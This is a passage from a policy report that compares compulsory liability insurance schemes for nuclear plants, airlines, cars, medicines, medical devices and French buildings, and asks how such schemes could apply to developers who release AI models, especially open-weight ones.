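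Private insurers have not offered much more cover as they have gained experience. The 1957 limit of $60 million was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, while the limit in 2019 was $450 million. Membership of the pool also fell from 58 companies in 1998 to 23 in 2019, although the remaining companies are mostly large and each carries more of the risk.

American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes how the pool's engineers inspect plants during design, construction and operation. They collect information for pricing and recommend ways to prevent accidents. They also coordinate with the NRC and with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body.

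NEIL requires its members to join INPO, which can put pressure on a utility. According to Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, a utility once ignored warnings until INPO took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Wolak and Taylor compare risk regulation in nuclear power and finance. They credit INPO with thorough monitoring and strong incentives, but caution that some methods cannot move from one industry to another. It is hard to tell how much safety the insurers add, because the NRC and INPO inspect the same plants.

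### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, releasing a very small amount of radioactivity. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children nearby to leave. The insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours, where they advanced money for food and lodging. Some families later sent back what they had not spent.

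The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Altogether, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half the $140 million then available in the first layer. Insurers paid the plant's operator another $300 million under its property policy, according to the Insurance Information Institute's *Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*.

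The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 1980 that the Three Mile Island accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so the operator kept its legal defences. An AI law that reserved strict liability for officially declared catastrophes could likewise leave victims of a serious but smaller accident to prove negligence.

No American accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how smoothly the owners would pay. Most of the insurers' experience is with lawsuits over alleged radiation exposure. Arceneaux and colleagues report that 243 incidents had cost the pool about $371 million by the end of 2018, including about $291 million for ten class actions. Leaving out compensation in two unusually large cases, the pool spent nearly $15 on legal and other claims expenses for every $1 it paid to claimants.

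American Nuclear Insurers concludes that most of these class actions had no legal basis. Victims with good claims may also have struggled to prove them, because it is hard to show that a small dose of radiation decades ago caused a particular cancer. People harmed with an untraceable copy of a model would have similar difficulty. The pool's legal costs also reduce the money left for compensation.

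### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because it spares the nuclear industry the cost of insuring against its worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three reactors released radioactive material and the damage exceeded $90 billion. For a similar accident at three American reactors, the cap would be $47.8 billion, so victims or taxpayers would bear at least $42 billion of the damage.

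The subsidy's value is much harder to establish than its existence, because it depends on the probability of accidents that have rarely happened. In *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, Horst models regulators, operators, insurers and consumers, partly to correct earlier estimates.

Trout replies that a company's liability is already capped by what it can pay before going bankrupt, so a legal cap well above that amount, combined with compulsory insurance, protects victims better than unlimited liability that the company cannot cover. This argument is convincing with regard to compensation, since few utilities could pay $16.3 billion on their own.

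It is less convincing as an argument about how careful reactor owners will be. Suppose a company owns one reactor and has $5 billion in assets. Without the Act, a terrible accident could cost it all $5 billion. The total cap under the Act is higher than that, but after the company's insurers pay the first $500 million, the company itself owes at most $165.9 million, the same as the owner of a well-run reactor in another state.

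Other pressures make up some of the difference. A careless owner may lose its reactor, and the other owners have a strong reason to watch it because they would share the bill. *Hostages of Each Other* is the title of a 1996 book about the industry by the political scientist Joseph Rees. But a developer whose published model helps someone attack a hospital still has its computers, staff and original weights, so without financial liability it would have less to lose than the owner of a wrecked reactor.

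### Stolen, lost and abandoned nuclear material

The nearest nuclear equivalent to losing control of a model is losing control of radioactive material. Two treaties from the 1960s, the Paris Convention and the Vienna Convention, cover liability for this. According to WNTI's *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026), governments created this special liability system early in the development of nuclear power because they saw a need for common rules on compensating victims.

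The current *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2022) makes an operator liable for damage caused by nuclear substances from its installation, even if it was careful. If the substances have passed through several installations and are outside all of them when they cause damage, the last operator to hold them is liable, unless another operator has taken charge of them or accepted liability in writing. Theft does not end the liability, because a thief is not an operator. The operator must compensate the victims itself, but it can try to recover the money from an individual who caused the damage on purpose. Member countries must normally set the operator's liability at €700 million or more per incident.

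Both treaties originally gave victims ten years from the incident to sue. If the nuclear material had been stolen, lost or abandoned, they also had to sue within twenty years of that event. Victims harmed in 2015 by material stolen in 2000 would have had until 2020 to sue, and those harmed in 2021 would have had no claim.

Amendments to the Vienna Convention in 1997 and the Paris Convention in 2004 removed the twenty-year ceiling and gave victims thirty years from the incident to sue over deaths and injuries, and ten years for other damage. The Paris amendment came into force only in 2022, and countries that have not adopted the Vienna amendment still apply the older rule. Private insurers were reluctant to cover injury claims made more than ten years after an accident, so some governments agreed to provide that cover.

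Under the amended rules, an operator can remain liable for stolen material for as long as the material stays dangerous. This supports holding a developer liable for later use of weights it can no longer control. But the comparison is closest when someone steals a developer's secret weights, and it is weaker for open-weight developers because they release their weights on purpose.

Nuclear law treats deliberate transfers differently. An operator that sends material to another operator can also transfer the liability. If it sends material to someone in a country outside the Paris Convention, its liability under the treaty for incidents in transit ends when the material is unloaded there. The treaty also excludes radioisotopes that have left a nuclear installation and are ready for medical, industrial or scientific use.

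That last exclusion covers some very dangerous objects. In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a caesium source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic and broke it open, and four people died. Brazil had not joined either treaty, but even the Paris rules would have excluded a finished medical source like this from the operator's special liability, leaving victims to rely on ordinary law. A published model is more like the caesium source than like stolen reactor fuel, because its maker finished it and deliberately released it.

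The standard American policy has a similar limit. It covers nuclear material at the site, in transit to or from it, or dispersed from the site without intent to give up possession. The NRC lists theft and sabotage during transport, storage and reactor operation among the incidents that can lead to claims. But according to a 2011 NRC fact sheet, the Act does not require cover for theft or sabotage after planned transport has ended.

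Unlike the annual policies most companies buy, the policy continues until someone cancels it or claims exhaust the limit, which American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* puts at $500 million for the lifetime of the site. Cover continues while the owner dismantles the reactor, and afterwards if used fuel remains on the site. If the policy ends, victims normally have ten more years to claim for harm that happened while it was in force. After an extraordinary occurrence, they have twenty years from the event.

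This arrangement works because the owner still holds the dangerous material and needs a licence to keep it, so the NRC can make the owner continue paying premiums. After releasing a model, a publisher needs no licence for the copies other people hold. A continuous policy would therefore be less secure than a long policy paid for before release.

### Aircraft weight as a measure of danger

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 785/2004* (2004) sets minimum insurance for airlines and other aircraft operators that fly within, into, out of or over the EU. The required cover for people and property on the ground depends on the aircraft's maximum take-off weight. The amounts are in special drawing rights (SDRs), an International Monetary Fund unit based on a basket of currencies and worth somewhat more than a US dollar. The table shows five of the ten bands.

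| Maximum take-off weight | Example | Minimum cover per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 kg | Many ultralights | 0.75 million SDRs |
| 1,000 kg to under 2,700 kg | Cessna 172 | 3 million SDRs |
| 12,000 kg to under 25,000 kg | ATR 72 | 80 million SDRs |
| 50,000 kg to under 200,000 kg | Boeing 737-800 | 300 million SDRs |
| 500,000 kg or more | Airbus A380 | 700 million SDRs |

The European Commission (2008) explains that the weight bands reflect how much damage each type of aircraft could do. Weight is easy to check because it appears in the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. EU countries can refuse landing rights to a foreign airline without enough insurance, but they have no comparable way to keep out a foreign model that people download at home.

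The regulation leaves liability to national law. When the Commission wrote, some countries required victims to prove fault and others held operators strictly liable, sometimes up to a limit. Lawmakers could similarly make insurance compulsory for AI developers before settling the liability rules, but the same insurance policy might then pay victims in one country and not in another.

An aircraft's weight is a reasonable guide to the damage from an accidental crash but a poor guide to the damage from deliberate misuse. The two Boeing 767s that terrorists flew into the World Trade Center in 2001 would need only 300 million SDRs of cover each under the EU rules, a small fraction of what insurers lost in the attacks. An insurer that relied on training compute could misjudge the damage from misuse of an AI model in the same way.

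### A week's notice in September 2001

Before the 11 September attacks, insurers commonly excluded war and terrorism from airline policies and then restored the cover for a small charge. They could cancel this cover at seven days' notice, and on 17 September 2001 they gave notice that it would end on 24 September. They offered to replace it with only $50 million of third-party cover per airline, at an additional $1.25 per passenger.

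Many airlines could not operate on those terms, because aircraft lessors, lenders and some governments required much more cover. On 22 September EU finance ministers agreed that member states could provide it temporarily. Britain set up a scheme to insure losses above the $50 million that private insurers still covered.

In the United States, President George W. Bush signed an emergency law the same day. For terrorist acts in the next 180 days, it allowed the government to cap an airline's liability to third parties at $100 million and pay the rest. For the September attacks themselves, it capped the airlines' liability at their existing insurance coverage and created a public fund that eventually paid victims about $7 billion.

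The European schemes ended in October 2002, after private insurers began offering higher limits again. The US government continued selling war-risk insurance to airlines until December 2014, more than thirteen years after it began doing so as an emergency measure.

After the September 11 attacks, several companies left the American nuclear insurance pool because its policies cover terrorism at reactors. The pool also replaced its separate terrorism limits for each site with a single limit for the whole industry, which lasted until Congress created a federal terrorism reinsurance programme in 2002. Arceneaux and colleagues expect the pool would probably return to a single limit if that programme ended.

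The EU regulation of 2004 requires airlines to insure against war and terrorism, as the Irish Aviation Authority's *Insurance Requirements for Air Carriers and Aircraft Operators* explains. Lawmakers had learned that an insurance mandate can become impossible to meet within days, so they let airlines buy cover with one total limit for all accidents if insurers stop offering the full amount for each accident.

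Governments also tried to agree on a permanent system. In May 2009 a diplomatic conference in Montreal adopted a convention on damage from "unlawful interference", such as hijacking. Airlines would be strictly liable for harm to people on the ground, up to a limit of 0.75 million to 700 million SDRs, depending on the aircraft's weight. An international fund, financed by charges on passengers and cargo, would then pay up to 3 billion SDRs more per event. To come into force, the convention needed ratification by 35 states whose airports together handled at least 750 million departing passengers a year, and it has never done so.

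The 2001 withdrawal shows why an airline-style policy would not work for published weights. Governments had a week to act because airlines that lost their insurance could keep their aircraft on the ground. A publisher cannot recall weights it has released, so a mandate would have to prevent insurers from cancelling after release. But airline insurers had been willing to cover terrorism cheaply partly because they could cancel so quickly, so a ban on cancellation would raise the price and might drive some insurers away.

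### Copying the nuclear scheme for AI

In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes that developers of frontier models be strictly liable for harm from "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The law might define them by the cost of the damage, the type of technical failure, the use of biological or other weapons, or harm to critical infrastructure. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance.

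Trout expects insurers to supervise developers more effectively under this scheme than in ordinary markets. The risk would be too large for any single insurer, so insurers would have to form a pool. Without competitors, the pool could pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules without rivals benefiting for free, and it could make demands on developers without losing them to a more lenient insurer. Because it would have little claims data, it would have to study how accidents might happen. The American nuclear pool supports this prediction, since it employs its own engineers and faces no domestic competitor for liability cover. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, describes the nuclear system as a partnership between power companies, insurers and the federal government. AI insurers might therefore be less successful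 without a strong public regulator, and Trout does not expect insurance to replace regulation.

Trout defends the cap partly by arguing that raising it far above, say, $200 billion would reduce the number of developers without making them much more careful. A higher cap may not increase spending on care by much, but it could still make a disaster much less likely. If the disaster in the earlier worked example would cost $2 trillion instead of $10 billion, a developer with $200 billion at stake would spend about $106 million on care, and one with the full $2 trillion at stake would spend about $152 million. The extra $46 million would cut the chance of disaster from 0.01% to 0.001%, reducing the expected harm by $180 million.

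The comparison with nuclear power fits hosted models better than open-weight ones. Nuclear law makes the operator liable and largely protects the company that designed the reactor. The developer of a hosted model both designs and operates it. Once a developer publishes the weights, the operator may be a hospital, a bank or a criminal, and the developer's position is closer to the reactor designer's.

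Trout prefers to hold developers liable because they can usually prevent accidents most cheaply, especially as models become more autonomous and users have less influence over what they do. This reasoning works well when an AI agent causes a disaster on its own, but less well when a company carelessly removes a model's safeguards, because exclusive liability would protect that company from the victims' claims and leave the publisher to pay. A law could follow the Paris Convention by transferring liability to anyone who takes charge of the model and agrees to insure it, which some businesses might do but an anonymous user would not.

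The comparison with AI is also weak on inspection. An insurer can keep inspecting a reactor at a known address for decades. Airliners move, but each has a registration number and an operator that must keep maintaining it. An AI insurance pool would have to inspect models before publication, because it could not reach users' private copies.

The cap would also need a different definition of an incident. The Paris Convention treats a series of events with the same origin as one nuclear incident. Under similar wording, a court might decide that fifty attacks exploiting the same capability of a published model were a single incident, leaving all the victims to share one capped sum. A separate cap for each attack would protect victims better, but the insurer would face an unknown number of claims unless it also limited its total payments, as nuclear insurers do for each site.

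An insurance policy modeled closely on the American nuclear one could give developers a financial reason to publish their weights. If it covered only weights taken without the developer's consent, a developer would have to insure against theft but could avoid that cost by publishing the same weights itself. The duty to insure would therefore have to cover deliberate release explicitly.

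## Cars, medicines, medical devices and buildings

Nuclear operators and airlines keep control of what they insure. Car owners, however, lend their cars and sometimes have them stolen, and drug companies, device makers and builders permanently hand over their products. Many countries still require some or all of these groups to carry insurance or prove that they could pay compensation. These laws show how insurance can cover harm from something dangerous after it passes into someone else's control.

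### Insuring a car against whoever drives it

British law makes the user of a car, not the manufacturer, responsible for insuring it. Under *Part VI Third-Party Liabilities* of the Road Traffic Act 1988, nobody may use a motor vehicle on a public road, or let someone else use it, without cover for harm to other people. The compulsory cover has no upper limit for deaths and injuries, but need not exceed £1.2 million per accident for property damage. It is also an offence to be the registered keeper of an uninsured vehicle, with some exceptions, such as when the keeper has declared that the vehicle is being kept off the road.

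Insurers cannot avoid paying victims by relying on certain policy restrictions, including those on the driver's age or health, the condition of the car, the number of passengers, and the time or place of the journey. If an overloaded car with worn brakes hits a cyclist, the insurer must pay the cyclist, and can then recover the money from the person it insured. Insurers may still limit the purpose of a journey, for example to social and domestic use. In *RoadPeace v Secretary of State for Transport*, the road-victims' charity RoadPeace challenged the law that allows this.

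*Road Traffic Act 1988, Section 151* (1988) requires a car's insurer to pay a judgment that a victim wins against a thief or other driver the policy does not cover. The same £1.2 million limit applies to property damage. The main exception is for people who chose to ride in the car when they knew, or had reason to believe, that it was stolen. The insurer can recover the money from the driver, or from an insured person who caused or permitted the use of the car.

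A judgment published by Devereux Chambers describes one such claim. A part-time garage worker took a customer's Range Rover without permission, crashed it and went to prison. A man injured in the crash won a judgment against the driver and used section 151 to claim the money from the car owners' insurer.

The victim has to meet some conditions, such as telling the insurer about the lawsuit in time. Insurance Law Monthly's *Motor Vehicle Insurance* reports a Court of Appeal decision that these conditions are mandatory. An insurer can also avoid liability under section 151 if a court has declared the policy void because the customer lied to obtain it. Since November 2019, this defence has worked only if the court made the declaration before the accident.

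The Court of Appeal's decision in *Colley v Motor Insurers Bureau* (2022) shows why victims need someone other than the driver to claim from. The injured man had already won his case against the driver, but the court assumed the driver could not pay any significant award. The injured man therefore also sued the insurer and the Motor Insurers' Bureau.

British motor insurers set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau in 1946 to compensate victims of uninsured drivers, and it later began paying victims of drivers nobody can trace. Every company that sells compulsory motor cover must belong to it. Members fund it through a levy based on how much motor insurance they sell, so insured motorists bear the cost. After a hit-and-run, the victim applies to the Bureau and must show that the missing driver would have been liable. The Bureau restricts claims for property damage in these cases because a driver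 who hits a wall could easily invent another car to blame.

Deliberate harm does not necessarily end this protection. In *Gardner v Moore* (1984), the House of Lords held that the Bureau had to pay a man whom an uninsured driver had deliberately run down. But in 2012 the Court of Appeal let an insurer refuse to pay for damage to a building that its customer had deliberately driven into, because the policy excluded deliberate damage. Since 2019, British motor insurers have shared the cost of terrorist attacks with vehicles through the Bureau, so that the vehicle's insurer does not bear the whole loss.

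### Self-driving cars and altered software

If a car hits a cyclist while driving itself, there may be no careless driver to sue. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* therefore makes the car's insurer directly liable. The cyclist has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer also pays for injuries to the person who would otherwise have been driving, unless the accident happened entirely because that person let the car drive itself when that was inappropriate.

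The insurer can then recover its payment from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the car's manufacturer or another driver. The companies argue at length over who was at fault after the victim has been paid.

The Act allows one main exception, for software. Suppose an owner installs software that the policy forbids, which makes the car ignore speed limits, and the altered car injures both the owner and a cyclist. The insurer may refuse to compensate the owner if the policy says so. It must still pay the cyclist, but can reclaim that money from the owner as far as the policy allows. The same applies if the owner failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

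The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* keeps this arrangement, including the software exception, and adds a licensing system. The government will authorise vehicles that can drive themselves, replacing the list it keeps under the 2018 Act, and each vehicle will need a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), this company must be competent, of good repute and in good financial standing.

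The 2024 Act also rewords the insurer's duty so that it applies when an "insured person" is using the car. A victim of a stolen car that was driving itself might therefore have to rely on section 151 or the Bureau. The department said in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, that it was working with the Bureau to make sure victims of uninsured self-driving cars could claim. It also asked whether insurance could help show that a company was in good financial standing, but did not propose an amount.

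Several of the new powers depend on the government being able to reach the car or its users after the sale. The government can suspend an authorisation, and the explanatory notes mention switching off a self-driving feature remotely as one way to stop people using it unlawfully. If the responsible company no longer exists, the government can withdraw the authorisation without the company's involvement. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also extends the existing offence of tampering with a vehicle to its software, but does not prevent legitimate modifications. According to Digital Policy Alert, that change took effect on 1 January 2026.

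Insurers need to know whether the car or a human was driving, so they want access to the car's data. The department is considering requiring companies to keep certain records for 39 months, which covers the three years injured people usually have to sue, plus three months to retrieve the data. Hogan Lovells' *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation* notes that it is still undecided how much of this data insurers will get, or how.

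Most of this system is too new to have produced much evidence. According to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), permits for driverless passenger services became available in law in May 2026, but the provisions of the 2024 Act not yet in force are due to take effect only from late 2027. London's first robotaxi service did not use the new permits. Its cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, so the law still requires a human driver (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026).

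### The same rules for a fine-tuned model

A law could treat a published model like a car and make the publisher's insurer pay first. Suppose a clinic downloads a medical model, fine-tunes it badly, and harms both a patient and its own business. Under a rule like the one for altered cars, the insurer would pay the patient, recover that money from the clinic, and refuse the clinic's own claim. The patient would not have to work out whether the original model or the fine-tuning was at fault.

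This would work reasonably well when the person who altered the model is easy to find and can pay, but badly when a criminal removes the safeguards at home. The publisher's insurer would then have to compensate the victims and would have nobody to recover the money from. Motor insurers face the same difficulty with thieves, but each theft involves only one car, and most thefts do not lead to a serious injury.

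The car rule also relies on a contract between the car's owner and the insurer. The policy specifies prohibited alterations, and the premium can reflect the owner's record. Someone who downloads a model has no contract with the publisher's insurer. The publisher could put prohibitions in the model's licence, but it cannot tell who is breaking them.

Fine-tuning is also one of the main reasons people want open weights, whereas few people buy a car to rewrite its software. A policy that prohibited every alteration would take away much of the benefit of the release. A narrower list might prohibit removing safeguards or training the model on dangerous material, but fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken safeguards by accident, so the clinic might break the policy without knowing it. The 2018 Act handles a similar problem by protecting an insured person who is not the policyholder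 and did not know that an alteration was prohibited.

The rule on missed updates fits open-weight models even less well. A carmaker knows which cars need an update and can usually send it to them. A publisher can offer a corrected model, but people who want the old one for its faults will keep it. A business that ignored a well-publicised correction could still fairly lose some of its protection, as the owner of a self-driving car can.

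Putting the duty to insure on the businesses that use AI might follow the motoring model more closely. A hospital's insurer would pay an injured patient first, then claim from the publisher if the original model was defective. The insurer would know the hospital, could check which version it ran, and could change the premium each year. The insurer, rather than the patient, would bear the risk that the publisher could not pay. The rule would not help people harmed by a criminal using a private copy of the model.

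### Germany's compulsory cover for medicines

Germany requires the company that puts a medicine on the market to prove that it can pay compensation for injuries the medicine causes. The rule followed the thalidomide disaster. Between 1957 and 1961, the German company Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative, and pregnant women who took it gave birth to thousands of children with severe malformations. Grünenthal agreed in 1970 to pay 100 million marks in compensation, and the government added more. Parliament passed a new Medicines Act in 1976.

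Section 84 of the Act makes the company strictly liable for deaths and serious injuries if a medicine, used as intended, has harmful effects that are unacceptable in light of medical knowledge. The company is also liable if the harm results from inadequate product information. Since 2002, if a patient shows that the medicine could have caused the injury in the circumstances of the case, courts presume that it did. The company can rebut this presumption by pointing to another likely cause.

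Section 94 requires the company to have enough insurance, or a large enough bank guarantee, to meet this liability. The Act caps the company's liability under section 84, so the insurer knows its largest possible loss. For lump-sum payments, the caps are €600,000 per person and €120 million in total for everyone harmed by the same medicine.

The €120 million limit is enough to pay 200 people the full individual amount. If claims exceeded it, each person would receive a proportionate share. Thalidomide affected around 5,000 children in West Germany, which would have left about €24,000 for each. Victims may still sue for more under ordinary law, but they usually have to prove fault or a defect, and companies don't have to hold cover for the extra amount.

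Even €120 million was more than individual insurers wanted to risk on one product. One bad medicine can injure thousands of people, so many claims can come at once. German insurers therefore created a pharmaceutical reinsurance pool. The company's insurer keeps the first part of the loss and passes most of the rest to the pool, whose members share the premiums and the claims.

A pool of this kind could also help with the correlated losses from a widely copied model. The legal limit would need more thought. It makes the cover possible because insurers know the most they can lose on a medicine, but it leaves the victims of a very large disaster underpaid. German law also covers only medicines used as intended, so a poisoner's victim cannot claim under section 84 from the company that made the pills. If lawmakers copied that condition for AI, the compulsory cover would pay when a medical model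 gave a patient the wrong dose, but not when a model helped someone attack a hospital.

### The European rule for medical devices, and the PIP implants

The European Union has a much vaguer requirement for medical devices. Article 10(16) of Regulation 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to have measures that provide "sufficient financial coverage" for their potential liability. The measures must be proportionate to the type of device, its risk class and the size of the business. The regulation sets no amount and does not require insurance.

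Adjusting the requirement to the danger of the device makes sense, but adjusting it to the size of the business is harder to defend, because a small company's device can injure as many people as a large company's. By Shavell's reasoning, the small company also has too few assets at stake to give it enough reason to be careful. The concession keeps small manufacturers in business but leaves their patients with less cover if something goes wrong. Lawmakers would make the same trade-off if they let a small laboratory publish a powerful model with less cover than a large one.

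The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world, shows what can happen to patients when the maker cannot compensate them. In March 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling many of the implants with a cheaper industrial silicone gel that regulators had not approved. The company went into liquidation within weeks, and a court later sentenced its founder to four years in prison for fraud.

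French law required PIP to carry liability insurance, and PIP had a policy with a company that is now part of Allianz. But the policy covered only harm that occurred in France and its overseas territories. A German woman whose PIP implants had to be removed sued Allianz in Germany and argued that the restriction discriminated against patients elsewhere in the EU.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected her argument in June 2020, in case C-581/18. EU law at the time did not require device makers to carry liability insurance, so the general ban on discrimination by nationality did not apply to the policy. Women with the same implants could therefore have different rights against the insurer depending on where the harm occurred.

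Territorial limits on cover would be an even larger problem for model weights, because people in any country can download them within minutes of publication. A policy that covered harm only in the publisher's home country would satisfy a carelessly drafted mandate but leave out most potential victims. Worldwide cover would protect them, but the insurer would have to price the risk of lawsuits under many legal systems.

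PIP had also hidden its gel from inspectors, and Allianz asked the French courts to annul the policy for that reason. A rule like the one for British cars would stop an insurer from using its customer's lies as a reason not to pay victims.

Many of the women with PIP breast implants sued TÜV Rheinland, the German organisation that had certified PIP's quality controls. German courts had rejected an earlier patient's claim, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. When a manufacturer has no money, the people it harmed look for another party that can pay, so an outside tester that approved an AI model for release might face similar claims.

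### Ten years of cover for a French building

In France, a builder is liable, without proof of fault, for any serious defect that appears within ten years of handing over the work and makes the building unsound or unfit for its purpose. A 1978 law known as the Spinetta Act requires two kinds of insurance to pay for such defects throughout the ten years.

The builder must have liability insurance. An annual policy covers every project that starts during the year, and the cover for each project continues without further premiums until the ten years are over, even if the builder changes insurers or goes out of business. Before work begins, the person commissioning the building must buy a separate policy that pays for repairs and passes to later owners.

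Faure and Li call the first kind third-party cover, because it pays for harm the policyholder does to others, and the second kind first-party cover, because the person who might suffer the loss buys it. Both can apply to the same damage. Suppose a builder finishes a house in 2020 and closes in 2023, and the foundations crack in 2027. The current owner claims on the owner's policy, and the insurer normally has 60 days to decide whether the damage is covered. If it is, the insurer pays for the repairs and then recovers the money from the closed builder's insurer. As with self-driving cars, the two insurers argue about responsibility after the victim has been paid.

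The owner's insurer sets its price at the start, so it wants to see the plans, the soil survey and the builders' qualifications. The law also requires an independent technical inspector, who may not design or build anything, for large or complicated buildings, and insurers often ask for one on other projects. The owner chooses and pays the inspector, but a lenient inspection would leave the owner with a bad building, so the arrangement avoids some of the conflict of interest that Weil sees when AI developers hire their own auditors.

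Building-defect insurance is the closest existing parallel to a single premium paid before a model's release. The insurer inspects while the builder can still correct mistakes, and it remains responsible after the builder has gone. But a building's defects mostly exist at handover, and the loss is roughly limited to the cost of repair or rebuilding. A model's danger can grow after release as people find new uses for it, and the harm has no similar limit. Standard French policies also exclude damage from abnormal use.

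### The insurers that failed

Ten-year cover is useful only if the insurer can still pay claims years later. In the 2010s, several small insurers based outside France sold builders' insurance in France at low prices. EU rules allowed them to do this while regulators in their home countries supervised their finances. Some collapsed within a few years.

| Insurer | Where it was based | What happened |
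|---|---|---|
| Gable Insurance | Liechtenstein | Bankruptcy in 2016 |
| Alpha Insurance | Denmark | Bankruptcy in 2018 |
| Qudos Insurance | Denmark | Bankruptcy in 2018 |
| CBL Insurance Europe | Ireland | Administration in 2018, then liquidation |
| Elite Insurance | Gibraltar | Stopped selling policies in 2017; administration in 2019 |

Builders whose insurer had failed were still liable for their earlier work, so they had to buy new cover for it or bear the risk themselves. If the builder had also closed, the owner could be left with a claim in a foreign insolvency. France extended its guarantee fund to customers of failed insurers from other European countries, but only for owners' policies taken out or renewed from July 2018. This was too late for most people who had bought cover from the companies in the table.

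When claims take years to arrive, an insurer can easily charge too little without anyone noticing. Suppose it collects €10 million a year in premiums for policies that will eventually cost it €15 million. If no claims arrive for the first four years, it will have €40 million in the bank and look successful, although it already owes €60 million. It can pay old claims with new premiums for a while, but the shortfall grows with every policy it sells.

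Ratings did not reliably give early warning. AM Best rated CBL Insurance, the New Zealand company in the same group as the Irish insurer, A− until shortly before it collapsed in 2018. That is one step below the A that Trout gives as an example of a suitable rating for an AI insurer. A regulator that relied on long policies for model releases would have to check each insurer's reserves throughout the term and decide whether to accept insurers supervised abroad.

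### Counting copies and tracing harm

All these mandates depend on facts about cars, pills, implants and buildings that do not hold for published weights.

| Insured thing | Can the insurer tell how many there are? | Can the victim usually identify the source? | Does compulsory cover extend to deliberate misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British car | Yes, from the vehicle register | Yes, from the number plate | Often, for injuries |
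| German medicine | Yes, from sales | Yes, from the packet or prescription | No |
| Implant in the EU | Yes, from sales and device identifiers | Yes, from the patient's implant card | No, only defects |
| French building | Yes, each is a known site | Yes, from the address and contracts | No |
| Open-weight model | No | Often not | It would have to, to pay for the worst harms |

Counting lets an insurer match its income to its risk. Suppose each copy of a model has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a £10 million loss for which the publisher is liable, so the expected loss is £1 per copy. An insurer of cars with that risk would charge each owner at least £1, and its income would rise with the number of cars. The model's insurer collects one premium before release, without knowing whether it needs £100,000 to cover 100,000 copies or £10 million to cover 10 million. Download figures later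 give it a rough idea of the risk, but one download can become a thousand copies, and many copies are never used.

The danger from an open-weight model depends on who has copies of it, so even a perfect count of the copies would not be enough to measure the risk. The worst harms would probably come from a few people who set out to cause them, and ten more copies in the hands of capable attackers could matter more than a million in the hands of students. Most car crashes, by contrast, are accidents, and their frequency changes slowly from year to year.

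Insurers can also influence which cars people drive. Weil points out that American motor insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. The insurers benefit as safer cars gradually replace dangerous ones. A similar institute for AI could make new models safer, but old models would not wear out as cars do.

The simplest idea to borrow from motor insurance would be a bureau that compensates victims of untraced models, which could pay them without finding the attacker. Insured members would fund it through a levy, and the amount would depend on how much of the harm came from people outside the system. If uninsured and untraced drivers cause 5% of all losses, the levy adds about 5% to what insured drivers pay for claims. If anonymous users caused 80% of losses from open-weight models, insured publishers and businesses would have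 to pay five times the cost of their own claims. Some would leave the system or keep their models private, and the remaining members would have to pay even more.

The bureau would also have to decide which attacks to pay for. A hit-and-run victim can usually show that a car was involved, even if nobody knows whose. After a cyberattack, it may be impossible to show that the attacker used AI, let alone an open-weight model. Requiring such proof would exclude many genuine victims, but without it AI developers would in effect be paying to insure the public against cybercrime.

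## How much cover insurers would sell, and what happens if they refuse

A mandate works only if somebody sells the cover it requires. At the end of 2026, many insurers are excluding AI losses from ordinary business policies, and the new AI policies have limits far below the $500 million or $2 billion that a rule for dangerous releases might require.

### What the market offers

American insurers base many of their business policies on standard wordings from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. The office's first exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, more than 60 insurance groups have applied to state regulators to use AI exclusions, mostly with this wording. The applicants include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. By April, regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests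 from large insurers.

An insurer with permission to exclude AI might not use that permission, and AIG says it has no current plans to. W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion is the broadest. It removes cover for any claim over the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover because the victim's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional-errors policies and that most policyholders had not checked theirs. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) includes an interview with Erin Kenneally, whose new company supplies evidence to underwriters. Kenneally thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it.

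Some firms do sell AI cover. The table uses CSIS's descriptions of five products and considers how each would suit a publisher of weights.

| Seller | What the cover pays for | Fit with an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that misses an agreed accuracy or error rate | Poor, because the publisher doesn't know what people will use the model for |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations, up to $25 million | Poor, because the main danger is a model that works well for an attacker |
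| Testudo | Lawsuits over a business's use of generative AI | Suits a hospital that runs the model, but not its publisher |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Losses from AI agents that meet its safety standard, up to $50 million | Poor, because the standard requires quarterly tests, which cannot reach private copies |
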